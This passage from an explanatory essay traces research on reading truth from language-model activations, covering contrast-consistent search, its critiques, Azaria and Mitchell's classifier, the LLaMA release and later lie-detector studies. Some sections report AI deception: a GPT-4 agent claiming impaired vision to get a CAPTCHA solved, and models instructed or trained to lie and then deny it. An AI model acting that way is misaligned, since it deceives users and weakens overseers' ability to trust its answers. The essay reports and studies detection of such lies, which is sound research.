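Burns and colleagues presented the work as a poster at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023. By then, others had already built on it. The paper that most clearly draws on it is *Inference-Time Intervention*, a June paper on steering by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023). They write "We follow CCS" when describing how they get at knowledge through activations, then name two differences. They wanted literal truth about the real world, and they wanted to know whether the directions affect what the model says or merely correlate with it. They also used the CCS direction as a baseline for steering.

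Marks and Tegmark begin by asking how to determine whether a model believes a given statement, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu had. They used CCS as one of their three kinds of probe, though they wrote that the original CCS probes generalised poorly, especially in models that predict one token after another. They wrote their own simple statements partly because they found the material of Burns and colleagues too complicated. When they fitted probes to city sentences and their negations, CCS transferred better than logistic regression.

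EleutherAI, an open research group, began a follow-up project in spring 2023 to make CCS more robust, because the method's accuracy varied a good deal between runs, datasets and models. By March the group was developing its own version of the code.

### Replications in spring 2023

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023), a forum post from March, was the most detailed early check of CCS. Roger reran a corrected version of the original code on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. A single CCS probe fitted to all the datasets did about as well as probes fitted to each one separately, which supports the claim that the method finds something the tasks share.

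The other results were less favorable to CCS. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets, partly because each probe was scored both ways, so an accuracy of 25% counted as 75%. On questions it had not been trained on, CCS sometimes had a loss above 0.20, worse than a constant output, because it gave both answers a high probability of being true or both a low one. In the last layer of GPT-J, adding "That's right!" after the answer considerably lowered the accuracy of CCS but did not affect logistic regression.

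Roger also ran the method repeatedly, each time forcing the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After twenty rounds, the probes were still nearly as accurate as the first. Yet removing just the direction between the means of the true and false statements reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance accuracy. A small example shows how both results can hold. If every true statement is at (1, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1), either coordinate alone separates them perfectly, although the two axes are perpendicular. But removing the diagonal direction (1, 1) moves every point to (0, 0), so no probe can tell them apart.

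Burns replied that he agreed with most of this but thought CCS still clearly beat random probes, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors by 80%. He also doubted that twenty accurate directions were twenty different candidates for truth. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space of thousands of dimensions, many boundaries will separate them, and they may all give the same answers. Roger was concerned that someone would have to decide which direction corresponds to the model's beliefs. That choice matters little while the candidates agree, but nobody would know whether they still agreed on questions that people can't check.

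In May 2023 Scott Emmons questioned whether the CCS loss function contributed much. Burns and colleagues had also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Emmons concluded that CCS's performance came mostly from the contrast pairs.

EleutherAI gives a mathematical reason for the similarity. If *A* and *B* are the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction, then

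Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The left side is large when the scores are spread widely, which resembles confidence, and when one score tends to be high while the other is low, which resembles consistency. The simpler method therefore searches for nearly the same thing as CCS, although it isn't explicitly designed to. This supports the intuition behind CCS but leaves little use for its special loss function.

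### Features that are consistent but not true

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most damaging criticism in December 2023. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, they proved that the consistency property isn't specific to knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both losses are zero.

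The proof shows that such probes exist in principle, but not that they could be linear or that fitting a probe would find them, so the argument depends largely on experiments. In the first, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They then fitted probes to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the random word with 100% accuracy.

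A probe can learn to detect the random word even though both texts in a pair end with the same one. Suppose that along some axis the "positive" and "negative" versions lie at 1.5 and −1.5 when the word is "Banana", but at 0.5 and −0.5 when it is "Shed". The averages are 1 and −1. Subtracting them leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for "Banana", and −0.5 and 0.5 for "Shed". A probe along this axis gives opposite answers within every pair, as the loss requires, but the word determines which version gets which answer.

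A second experiment used a less artificial distraction. Each prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurred twice. In a third experiment, the examples in the prompt showed that Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half the CCS probes answered as she would have, although they differed from the others only in their random starting points. The simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer in this experiment. Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all the experiments.

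Burns had anticipated part of this objection. In a post that accompanied the original paper, he suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because predicting internet text requires a model to track what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. They expect more elaborate consistency checks to have the same problem. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on this work, raises the possibility of looking instead for differences between how the model represents truth and how it represents other features.

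To deal with the random words, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, sort the pairs into clusters by their average activation and normalise each cluster separately. In the example above, the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs would each have their own average subtracted, which would make all four values 0. Clustering on the average of a pair is meant to protect the truth signal, which points in opposite directions in the two texts and so largely cancels out in the average. On Mistral-7B, an open-weights model, the accuracy of CCS with random words rose from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for logistic regression. Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce the result of the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, as standard CCS kept a high accuracy on three models. But they state that their method doesn't solve the harder problem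 of separating what a model knows from what it represents someone else as knowing.

CCS also has a hidden dependence on labels, because Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset so that each answer was correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail without this balance. Normalisation is a likely reason. If "Yes" is correct nine times out of ten, most "Yes" texts are true, so subtracting their average removes much of the difference between true and false texts that the probe is meant to detect. Researchers can't balance a dataset of questions that nobody can answer.

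### Tests closer to the original problem

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied models that had learned to give wrong answers, which none of the experiments so far had done. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. In one addition task, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In the main test, they fitted probes to easy questions in "Alice" prompts and applied them to hard questions in "Bob" prompts, where the model's output is unreliable.

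Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovers. CCS recovered 54%, the same as the simpler unsupervised method, while logistic regression on the same contrast pairs recovered 75%. CCS recovered only 15% when it was also trained on the hard, untrustworthy examples. These examples have no labels, and the ability to learn from them was supposed to justify using an unsupervised method.

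EleutherAI tried its own extension on the same models. The extension required the probe to score paraphrases of a statement similarly, and it could also use labels where they existed. The group describes the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful". Averaged over all layers, the best versions reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a plain difference in means, and rewarding negation consistency made the results worse.

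Researchers have continued trying to do without human labels, using methods other than contrast-consistent search. Burns and Marks both worked on *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which describes an algorithm for training a model without supervision. The algorithm matched training on human labels on TruthfulQA, on checking solutions to maths problems and on judging helpfulness. This is a much stronger practical result than contrast-consistent search's four-point gain over zero-shot answering, but it doesn't settle the problem of the vault, because people can judge the answers in all three tests.

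### Which studies depended on the paper

Roger's replication, Emmons's post, EleutherAI's extension and the DeepMind paper all examine CCS, so none of them would exist without it. Neither would much of Levinstein and Herrmann's critical study of July 2023. These works made the field look busier, but they aren't independent discoveries of a truth direction.

Azaria and Mitchell did not at first cite the CCS paper, and their experiment would presumably have gone ahead unchanged without it. Among the other main studies, inference-time intervention is the most likely to have come later or taken another form. Besides following CCS, Li and colleagues took the idea of fitting a second, perpendicular probe from Roger's post, and Patel had commented on a draft of that post. CCS gave them a direct precedent for choosing truth as their target, but they might have chosen it anyway. Probes and steering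 vectors already existed, and earlier studies had found that models could judge their own answers better than they produced them.

Without CCS, Marks and Tegmark would have had less of a dispute to settle, but some of it would have remained because Azaria and Mitchell's probes also failed on negated statements. Neither the simple datasets nor the difference in means came from CCS. Zou and colleagues probably depended on it less, since honesty was only one of many concepts they studied. Researchers had also taken differences between paired examples before CCS. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a direction for gender in word embeddings. Campbell and colleagues studied models instructed to lie, which Burns and colleagues had proposed as a test, though they knew of no existing set-up for it.

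The search for truth directions would probably have begun even if Burns and colleagues had not published CCS, because someone else could have tried the problem posed in Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report on a real model. Mallen and colleagues took their question directly from that report, and their best probe, unlike CCS, used labels. CCS probably brought the search forward by some months, and it made contrast pairs a standard tool.

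## Azaria and Mitchell's result without LLaMA or TruthfulQA

The first version of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, posted on 26 April 2023, has 17 references. They don't include the CCS paper, TruthfulQA, LLaMA or any work on linear probes, including Alain and Bengio's. The most closely related work it cites is a December 2022 study in which David Dale and colleagues used the internal workings of translation models to detect translations that were detached from their source text. Azaria, at Ariel University in Israel, and Mitchell, at Carnegie Mellon University, seem to have reached the problem through research on hallucination, the usual term for fluent output that a model has made up. They may have read work they didn't cite, but their experiment didn't use any of the omitted work either. That makes it the best available test of whether the other teams' shared resources were necessary.

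### Six topics and a small neural network

Azaria and Mitchell used OPT-6.7b, from a family of models that Meta had published in May 2022. They needed statements that were clearly true or false, covered unrelated topics, and concerned things the model had probably read about. They found no existing collection of such statements. FEVER, a well-known fact-checking dataset, pairs each claim with a passage that supports or refutes it, and it isn't divided by topic.

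Azaria and Mitchell built their own dataset of true and false sentences on six topics. For five of the topics, they started from a published table, such as a list of chemical elements and their properties. They used each row to write true sentences ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"). To make a false sentence, they took the value from another row chosen at random ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"), and drew again if the two values matched. For the sixth topic, they asked ChatGPT for well-known scientific facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 facts that at least one checker questioned. The dataset has 6,084 sentences: 1,458 on cities, 1,200 on companies, 1,008 on animals, 930 on elements, 876 on inventions and 612 on scientific facts.

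Azaria and Mitchell's classifier took the 4,096 numbers of one activation and passed them through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to produce a probability. Each unit in these layers computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, so the network can learn bent boundaries, while a linear probe can learn only flat ones. The classifier has about 1.09 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. They trained it for five passes over the data and did not tune its settings.

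Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for every topic with three random starting points. Memorising which cities lie in which countries would not help it judge statements about chemical elements.

Of the five layers Azaria and Mitchell tried, layer 20 of 32 did best, with an average accuracy of 71%. At that layer, the classifier got 81% on cities and on companies, 73% on inventions, 68% on scientific facts, 62% on elements and 61% on animals. Azaria and Mitchell guess that OPT's training text covered cities and companies better than elements and animals. Picking the best layer after seeing the test results slightly overstates the method's accuracy, but not by enough to matter here, since even the worst layer averaged 64%.

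The comparison methods did little better than guessing. The same classifier averaged 54% when given sentence representations from BERT, an older language model. Those representations contain plenty of information about wording, so the classifier's results with OPT are unlikely to have come from wording or from the classifier learning the facts itself. Asking OPT directly whether a sentence was true never gave more than 52% accuracy. Showing it three or five labelled examples from the same topic first, which the classifier did not get, raised this to about 54%. In the revised version, Azaria and Mitchell also compared the probabilities OPT assigned to each sentence after "It is true that" and after "It is false that", which gave 56%.

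The revision also reports a control with shuffled labels. The classifier reached 86.4% accuracy on its training sentences with the real labels, but only 62.5% with the shuffled ones. Azaria and Mitchell conclude that it lacks the capacity to memorise the data completely. That is doubtful, because even a linear probe can fit random labels on this many sentences, and five passes of training were probably too few. The gap between the two figures is still good evidence that the real labels follow a pattern in the activations. But accuracy falls from 86% to 71% on a new topic, so some of the pattern must be specific to the training topics.

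### Sentences that the model wrote

A filter for false statements has to work on text the model generates. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT a true sentence from outside their dataset, had it write the next sentence, and removed anything that was not a factual claim. This left 245 sentences. Three people checked them on the web, agreed almost 98% of the time, and found 48.6% of them true.

Classifiers trained on all six topics did worse here, with accuracies between 60% and 64% for the top four layers tested and 56% for the middle layer. They labelled about 70% of the sentences as true. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the classifier was labelling anything plausible as true, so they used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off and tested on the rest. At layer 28 the best cut-off averaged 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy rose to 71%. This improvement required labelled examples of sentences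 the model had generated, which were deliberately left out of training in the main test.

Layer 28 also replaced layer 20 as the best layer, and Azaria and Mitchell say they have no good guess why. They report that the difference is statistically significant, but at the ordinary cut-off it amounts to about eight of the 245 sentences. Retraining the classifier 14 times on the same data cannot show whether layer 28 would also beat layer 20 on another 245 sentences.

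Some of the labels are debatable too. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter. GPT-4 got 84.4% right when asked to mark each sentence true or false, so anyone who only wanted to catch OPT's mistakes would have done better to ask a stronger model. The classifier did provide evidence about OPT itself, which was nearly useless as a judge when asked directly.

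The probability that OPT assigns to a sentence can help to choose between two versions of that sentence, but it is a poor guide to whether a sentence taken alone is true. In an example from the first version of the paper, OPT gave the false sentence "Vaduz is a city in Belgium" a probability some 20,000 times higher than it gave the true sentence "Triesenberg is a city in Liechtenstein", because Triesenberg is a rare name.

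### What Llama 2 added

Azaria and Mitchell revised the paper in October 2023, and it appeared that December in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They had repeated the main test on Llama 2 7B with the same sentences and classifier. The two models are similar in size and have the same number of layers, so the comparison is unusually direct.

| Layer | OPT-6.7b | Llama 2 7B |
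|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 71.1% |

Llama 2's accuracy at its worst layer matched OPT's at its best. At each model's best layer, the error rate was 29% for OPT and 17% for Llama 2, the newer model. Accuracy rose from 73% to 89% on inventions, but only from 62% to 69% on elements. Llama 2's accuracy was highest at layer 16, the earliest tested, and fell steadily in later layers, so a layer before 16 might do even better.

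The newer model therefore made the signal much stronger, but the signal could be found without it. The improvement matters for how the field developed, since a result of 83% is easier to believe and build on than one of 71%. It is not direct evidence about the first LLaMA models, which were the ones available when most of the 2023 work began. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) provide the nearest evidence on those models in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b with similar success, then found that it failed on negated sentences.

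The revision also discusses contrast-consistent search (CCS) for the first time. Azaria and Mitchell object that CCS needs two versions of each prompt and training data from the same topic as the test. They also say it improves on direct questioning by about four percentage points, compared with nearly 20 for their own method. That comparison is unfair because OPT answered at chance level when asked directly, whereas the models that Burns and colleagues used did much better, which left less room for improvement. Both methods reached about 71% accuracy, on different models and tasks. The objection about training data is not quite right either, because CCS probes had transferred between datasets.

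### A classifier without a direction

A serious objection to counting this study among the discoveries of a truth direction is that a network can separate true statements from false ones without such a direction. Suppose a model's activations hold two numbers, *x* and *y*, with true statements at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so there is no truth direction. But a network with four units of the kind described above can compute |*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|, which is 2 for every true statement and −2 for every false one.

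The objection is correct. Marks and Tegmark allow for it in their introduction, where they draw the idea of a truth direction only from other teams' linear probes, but they later wrongly describe Azaria and Mitchell's method as logistic regression. Azaria and Mitchell never claimed to have found a direction. They report no linear classifier for comparison, so we can't tell from their figures how much the extra layers contributed. In November 2023, Campbell and colleagues fitted linear probes to an easier selection of the same sentences and got high accuracy at many places in the chat version of Llama 2 70B. That model is far larger than OPT, so their result doesn't show that linear probes would work as well on OPT.

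What the study supports is the broad finding, that truth can be read from activations, and not the narrow one.

### What the case rules out

Azaria and Mitchell got above-chance accuracy on unseen topics without LLaMA, TruthfulQA, contrast-consistent search or the linear probe, so none of these can have been necessary for that broad finding. One could reply that 71% is too weak to count as the finding, and that a convincing demonstration required better models. This is reasonable, but it turns the claim about LLaMA into one about the strength of the evidence.

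LLaMA and TruthfulQA may still have led other teams to start sooner or influenced their choice of models and questions, and one exception cannot show how often that happened. The case is also not evidence against the importance of open weights, because Azaria and Mitchell depended on a model they could download and run. That model, like LLaMA, came from Meta.

Azaria and Mitchell's result, however, makes the timing harder to explain, because they could have run much the same experiment in the summer of 2022. OPT had been available for almost a year, and GPT-J, which Burns and colleagues used, since 2021. The tables were public and the classifier was routine. Only the scientific facts, a tenth of the sentences, came from ChatGPT, and people could have written those. Something other than new tools may have prompted the experiment.

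### ChatGPT and the worry about confident falsehoods

Azaria and Mitchell say they did the work because language models give false information "with a confident tone", and people may believe it. They wanted software to run alongside a model and mark or delete statements that the classifier labelled false, and they planned to test whether this would increase users' trust. Worry about false information from language models had become common after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and it reached 100 million users within two months.

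In December 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that ChatGPT was good enough at some things to create "a misleading impression of greatness" (his post is reproduced in Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT fails*). By February 2023, *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) had a section on factual errors that seem credible. *In ChatGPT We Trust?* (2023), which appeared in the same month as the first version of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, tested ChatGPT's reliability because so many people were asking it questions in fields where they could not spot a mistake. A survey from that month, *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), already cited numerous papers on ChatGPT's limitations.

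All this shows only that the worry was widespread, but there is better evidence that it moved Azaria. He wrote a paper on ChatGPT's limitations dated 2022, within about a month of the launch, which describes how it produces more or less random digits when a calculation is too hard for it. In June 2023, Azaria, Azoulay and Reches (2023) devoted a section of *ChatGPT is a Remarkable Tool—For Experts* to wrong answers given confidently. In one test they gave ChatGPT a simple programming request in 30 wordings. It wrote a correct function 93% of the time but explained it correctly only 60% of the time. They also describe its inability to correct itself in the middle of an answer, and cite Azaria and Mitchell's paper as a way of mitigating this. Azaria was evidently studying ChatGPT's errors before, during and after the work on OPT, and treated the classifier as a partial remedy for them.

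The other main studies fit this explanation less well. Contrast-consistent search appeared too soon after ChatGPT's launch to be a response to it, and the central problem it addresses dates from 2021. Li and colleagues do mention ChatGPT users, who may have seen it answer a question wrongly in one context and correctly in another. But their introduction also cites contrast-consistent search and earlier evidence that models know more than their answers show, so ChatGPT may have been just a familiar example. Marks and Tegmark were more concerned with models that output statements they apparently know to be false. Their example is an agent based on GPT-4 that claimed to be a person with impaired vision to get someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. Campbell and colleagues mention the wide adoption of language models in their first sentence, then turn to deception, fraud and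 loss of control.

Introductions are weak evidence of motive in any case, since authors often write them last and choose examples that readers will recognise. The attention that ChatGPT drew to language models in general would have led to more papers on almost every aspect of them. Only the narrower worry about confident falsehoods gives a reason to look for truth in particular, and that worry was not new. *TruthfulQA* (2021) had already documented false answers from GPT-3, such as that coughing can help stop a heart attack.

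ChatGPT was therefore a partial cause. It probably explains why Azaria and Mitchell did their study when they did, and it may have added urgency to the work of Li and colleagues. Researchers who followed the debate on AI safety already had reasons to ask whether a model's words match what it represents internally. Azaria and Mitchell cited none of that debate, so ChatGPT's popularity and confident errors explain more about their study than about the other teams' work.

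## Meta's release of the LLaMA weights

OpenAI did not release ChatGPT's weights, so researchers had to use other models to study the internal workings behind confident falsehoods. Azaria and Mitchell used OPT. Most later teams used LLaMA, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023 in sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) gives a reason for the release that also applies to the truth studies. It says that restricted access had kept researchers from understanding how and why large models work, and that this had hindered progress on known problems such as misinformation.

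### The release, the leak and the derived models

Meta first offered the weights under a noncommercial research licence and decided case by case on applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the model (a file that lets people copy it from one another's computers) on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Five days later, Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that anyone could now download and alter the model, and that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

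In June the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to demand an explanation. They called the protections around LLaMA "seemingly minimal" and asked how many researchers Meta had approved (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They conceded that access to the full model allows kinds of research that are harder to do on closed systems such as GPT-4.

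The leak probably mattered less to the truth studies than the release itself, since academics could apply for access. The leak spared people the wait and gave access to those without an institutional affiliation. Willison (2023), a programmer who follows language models closely, wrote on 13 March that things speed up once people can experiment for themselves.

That day Stanford researchers published a version of LLaMA 7B that follows instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues describe in *Alpaca* (2023) how they fine-tuned it on 52,000 instructions with answers, generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight graphics processors, or 24 processor-hours, compared with the 82,432 Meta had spent on the original. Taori and colleagues write that academics had lacked an easily accessible model that came close to OpenAI's. In The Stanford Daily's *How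 Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), one of them, Tatsunori Hashimoto, credits LLaMA with much of Alpaca's performance. On 30 March LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) introduced a 13B model, fine-tuned for about $300 on some 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. LMSYS released the weights for noncommercial use. For their June paper on steering, Li and colleagues worked with LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna.

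On 18 July Meta (2023) announced Llama 2, free for commercial use as well as research. According to Techlomedia (2023), Meta had trained the new models on 40% more data and doubled the length of text they could take in. The wider licence made little difference to university teams, which had no product to sell, but the models were better. Llama 2 came out too late to explain any results from before the autumn, but the October and November papers could use it, and so could Azaria and Mitchell in their revision.

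### What a small team could run

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a graphics processor has to hold the weights in its memory, usually at two bytes each. The smallest LLaMA has 6.7 billion weights, so it needs 13.4 GB, plus a little for the activations. The 13B model needs 26 GB, and Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that it runs on a single V100, a processor Nvidia introduced in 2017. The 33B model needs 65 GB, which fits on one 80 GB A100, the standard research processor of 2023. The 65B model needs 130 GB, which takes two A100s. GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI did not release, has 175 billion of them and would need 350 GB.

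This arithmetic is the same for every model of a given size, so OPT-6.7b takes up as much memory as the smallest LLaMA. LLaMA gave teams a model with more knowledge, but it did not reduce the memory needed for probing.

Meta got strong performance from small models by training them for much longer than usual. A well-known 2022 rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of training compute gave about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues wanted models that needed little compute to run, and found that their 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens. They trained the 7B and 13B models on a trillion tokens and the two larger models on 1.4 trillion, all from publicly available data. The 13B model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, at less than a tenth of its size.

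Several open models were already available. The table compares them with LLaMA, using the MMLU scores that Touvron and colleagues report. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering the humanities, the sciences and other subjects, and guessing gives about 25%. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Memory at two bytes a weight | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 12 GB | – |
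| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 40 GB | 33.6% |
| OPT-30B | May 2022 | 30 billion | 60 GB | 26.1% |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 352 GB | – |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 11 billion | 22 GB | 55.1% |
| LLaMA 7B | February 2023 | 6.7 billion | 13 GB | 35.1% |
| LLaMA 13B | February 2023 | 13 billion | 26 GB | 46.9% |
| LLaMA 33B | February 2023 | 32.5 billion | 65 GB | 57.8% |
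| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65.2 billion | 130 GB | 63.4% |
| Pythia-12B | April 2023 | 12 billion | 24 GB | – |

GPT-3 scored 43.9%, so LLaMA 13B was the first model in its class that a university group could both inspect internally and compare with GPT-3. OPT-30B, which is more than twice the size of LLaMA 13B, scored barely above chance. BLOOM is larger than GPT-3 and needs at least five A100s. Touvron and colleagues list it, with OPT and GPT-NeoX, among the open models that could not compete with the best closed ones. Pythia came out after LLaMA, but EleutherAI trained it on only about 300 billion tokens because it wanted comparable models for research rather than the strongest possible one.

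The scores in the table can overstate LLaMA's advantage over earlier open models. Google's Flan-T5-XXL, an open model released four months earlier, scored higher than LLaMA 13B. Google had fine-tuned it to follow instructions, which helps on a test like MMLU, and it has the same encoder-decoder design as the older T5 models that Burns and colleagues had used. Fine-tuning also raised the score of a 30B version of OPT from 26.1% to 43.2%. The original OPT's low score must therefore be partly due to trouble with the question format, and a model can have information that it fails to use in a multiple-choice test.

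TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, is closer to the material used in the truth studies, because the model has to produce the fact itself. Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA answered 50.0% correctly at 7B, 56.6% at 13B, 65.1% at 33B and 68.2% at 65B. Gopher, a closed DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, scored 43.5%.

### Why the model has to know the facts

When asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca answered Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974. If a model has no better information than this, a probe has no basis for classifying "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" as true, however well chosen its direction is. Training on this example might even mislead the probe, because the sentence is labeled true but the model treats it as false.

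A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the model knows a fraction *k* of the facts in a balanced test set, that the probe is always right about those, and that it can only guess about the rest. Its accuracy is then

*a* = *k* + ½(1 − *k*) = ½(1 + *k*).

If a model has learned half the facts and a probe is at chance on the rest, the probe's accuracy can't exceed 75%. More generally, an accuracy of *a* implies that the model has learned at least 2*a* − 1 of the facts. For Azaria and Mitchell's probes, that means at least 42% for OPT (71% accuracy) and 66% for Llama 2 7B (83%). These figures are only illustrations, because knowledge comes in degrees and a probe may get some credit for detecting which sentences sound plausible. But they show how a probe could score poorly on a weak model even if the model has a good truth direction.

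The evidence that truth becomes easier to read in better models is fairly consistent, with some exceptions. The comparison between OPT and Llama 2 supports it, as does Bao and colleagues' finding that probes handle negation more reliably in larger models. Marks and Tegmark's failure on negated city sentences in Llama 2 70B is evidence against it, but a comment under the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that truth probes often do carry over to negated sentences in that model. According to the comment, this is a demanding test because the truth of the negated city sentences had a correlation of −0.63 with the probability the model gave them, so a probe that had found only likelihood would have got most of them wrong.

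Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made the broadest comparison, testing four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They gave each model quiz questions with instructions either to answer honestly or to lie, using 64 instructions of each kind, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral instruction. Two of the detectors were linear probes. One was trained on activations from Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, and the other used the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply to the question "did you lie in the last message?". The third detector was a classifier that used only the probabilities of the model's answers, and the fourth was a second language model that read the first one's written reasoning.

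All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The test left out questions a model could not answer, so greater knowledge cannot fully explain the improvement. Cooney and colleagues take the result as some evidence that a model's representation of its own honesty becomes more accessible as the model improves. However, the two detectors that don't use activations also improved, so capable models may just lie more consistently when told to.

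The improvement also applies only to lies told on instruction. When Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie, for instance to assume that the user was a woman and deny it when asked, the balanced accuracy of the probe based on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's success rates on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance. The probe that reads the reply to the follow-up question stayed more accurate, at 0.65.

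### Two published probes on LLaMA 30B

LLaMA helped critics as quickly as it helped discoverers. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the short version of a study by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, appeared on 30 June 2023, four months after Meta's announcement and nine weeks after Azaria and Mitchell's first version. In it, Levinstein and Herrmann call themselves "both philosophers, not ML people". They used the LLaMA model that is listed as 33B in Meta's paper but that most users call 30B. In the journal version, they thank Azaria and Mitchell for their code and data, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, for the use of its computers.

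Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, but added 10,000 sentences about capital cities, read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, and used layers 52, 56 and 60 of the model's 60. For each topic and layer, they trained ten classifiers on the other topics and reported the best. Accuracy on plain statements ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals. The capitals figure is partly due to overlap with the set about cities, and reporting the best of ten classifiers inflates all of the results, but the original finding clearly held up on the new model.

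Then they negated some of the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true. They tested classifiers that had seen no negated sentences, and then classifiers also trained on 550 negated sentences about companies and on the original versions of the negated facts.

| Layer | Plain facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, negated companies in training |
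|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

Results were similar for sentences about companies. Accuracy was 43% to 56% when the training data had no negations, and 57% to 63% when negated facts were added. At 37%, the classifier often gave the opposite of the right answer, as it would if it ignored the "not". Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers had probably learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences but not elsewhere.

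The first test supports this conclusion better than the second. The 550 negated sentences made up only about 3% of the training data for the negated facts, so a classifier that ignored negation would have lost very little accuracy in training. The choice of layers may also have lowered accuracy. All three were close to the output, whereas Azaria and Mitchell later got their best result on Llama 2 7B from the middle layer. In the last column of the table, accuracy is indeed highest at the earliest layer, though accuracy on the sentences about companies doesn't follow this pattern.

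LLaMA made this criticism more convincing. If Levinstein and Herrmann had run the same experiment on OPT, readers could easily have blamed a failure on the model's limited factual knowledge. LLaMA 30B answers about two-thirds of the quiz questions in TriviaQA.

Contrast-consistent search did worse still. Levinstein and Herrmann paired each sentence with its negation. These pairs resemble the examples in Burns and colleagues' text more than the film reviews and other tasks in their experiments. The probes reached a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At layer 56 the probe gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, so it had learned to detect the word "not", which the normalisation should have hidden.

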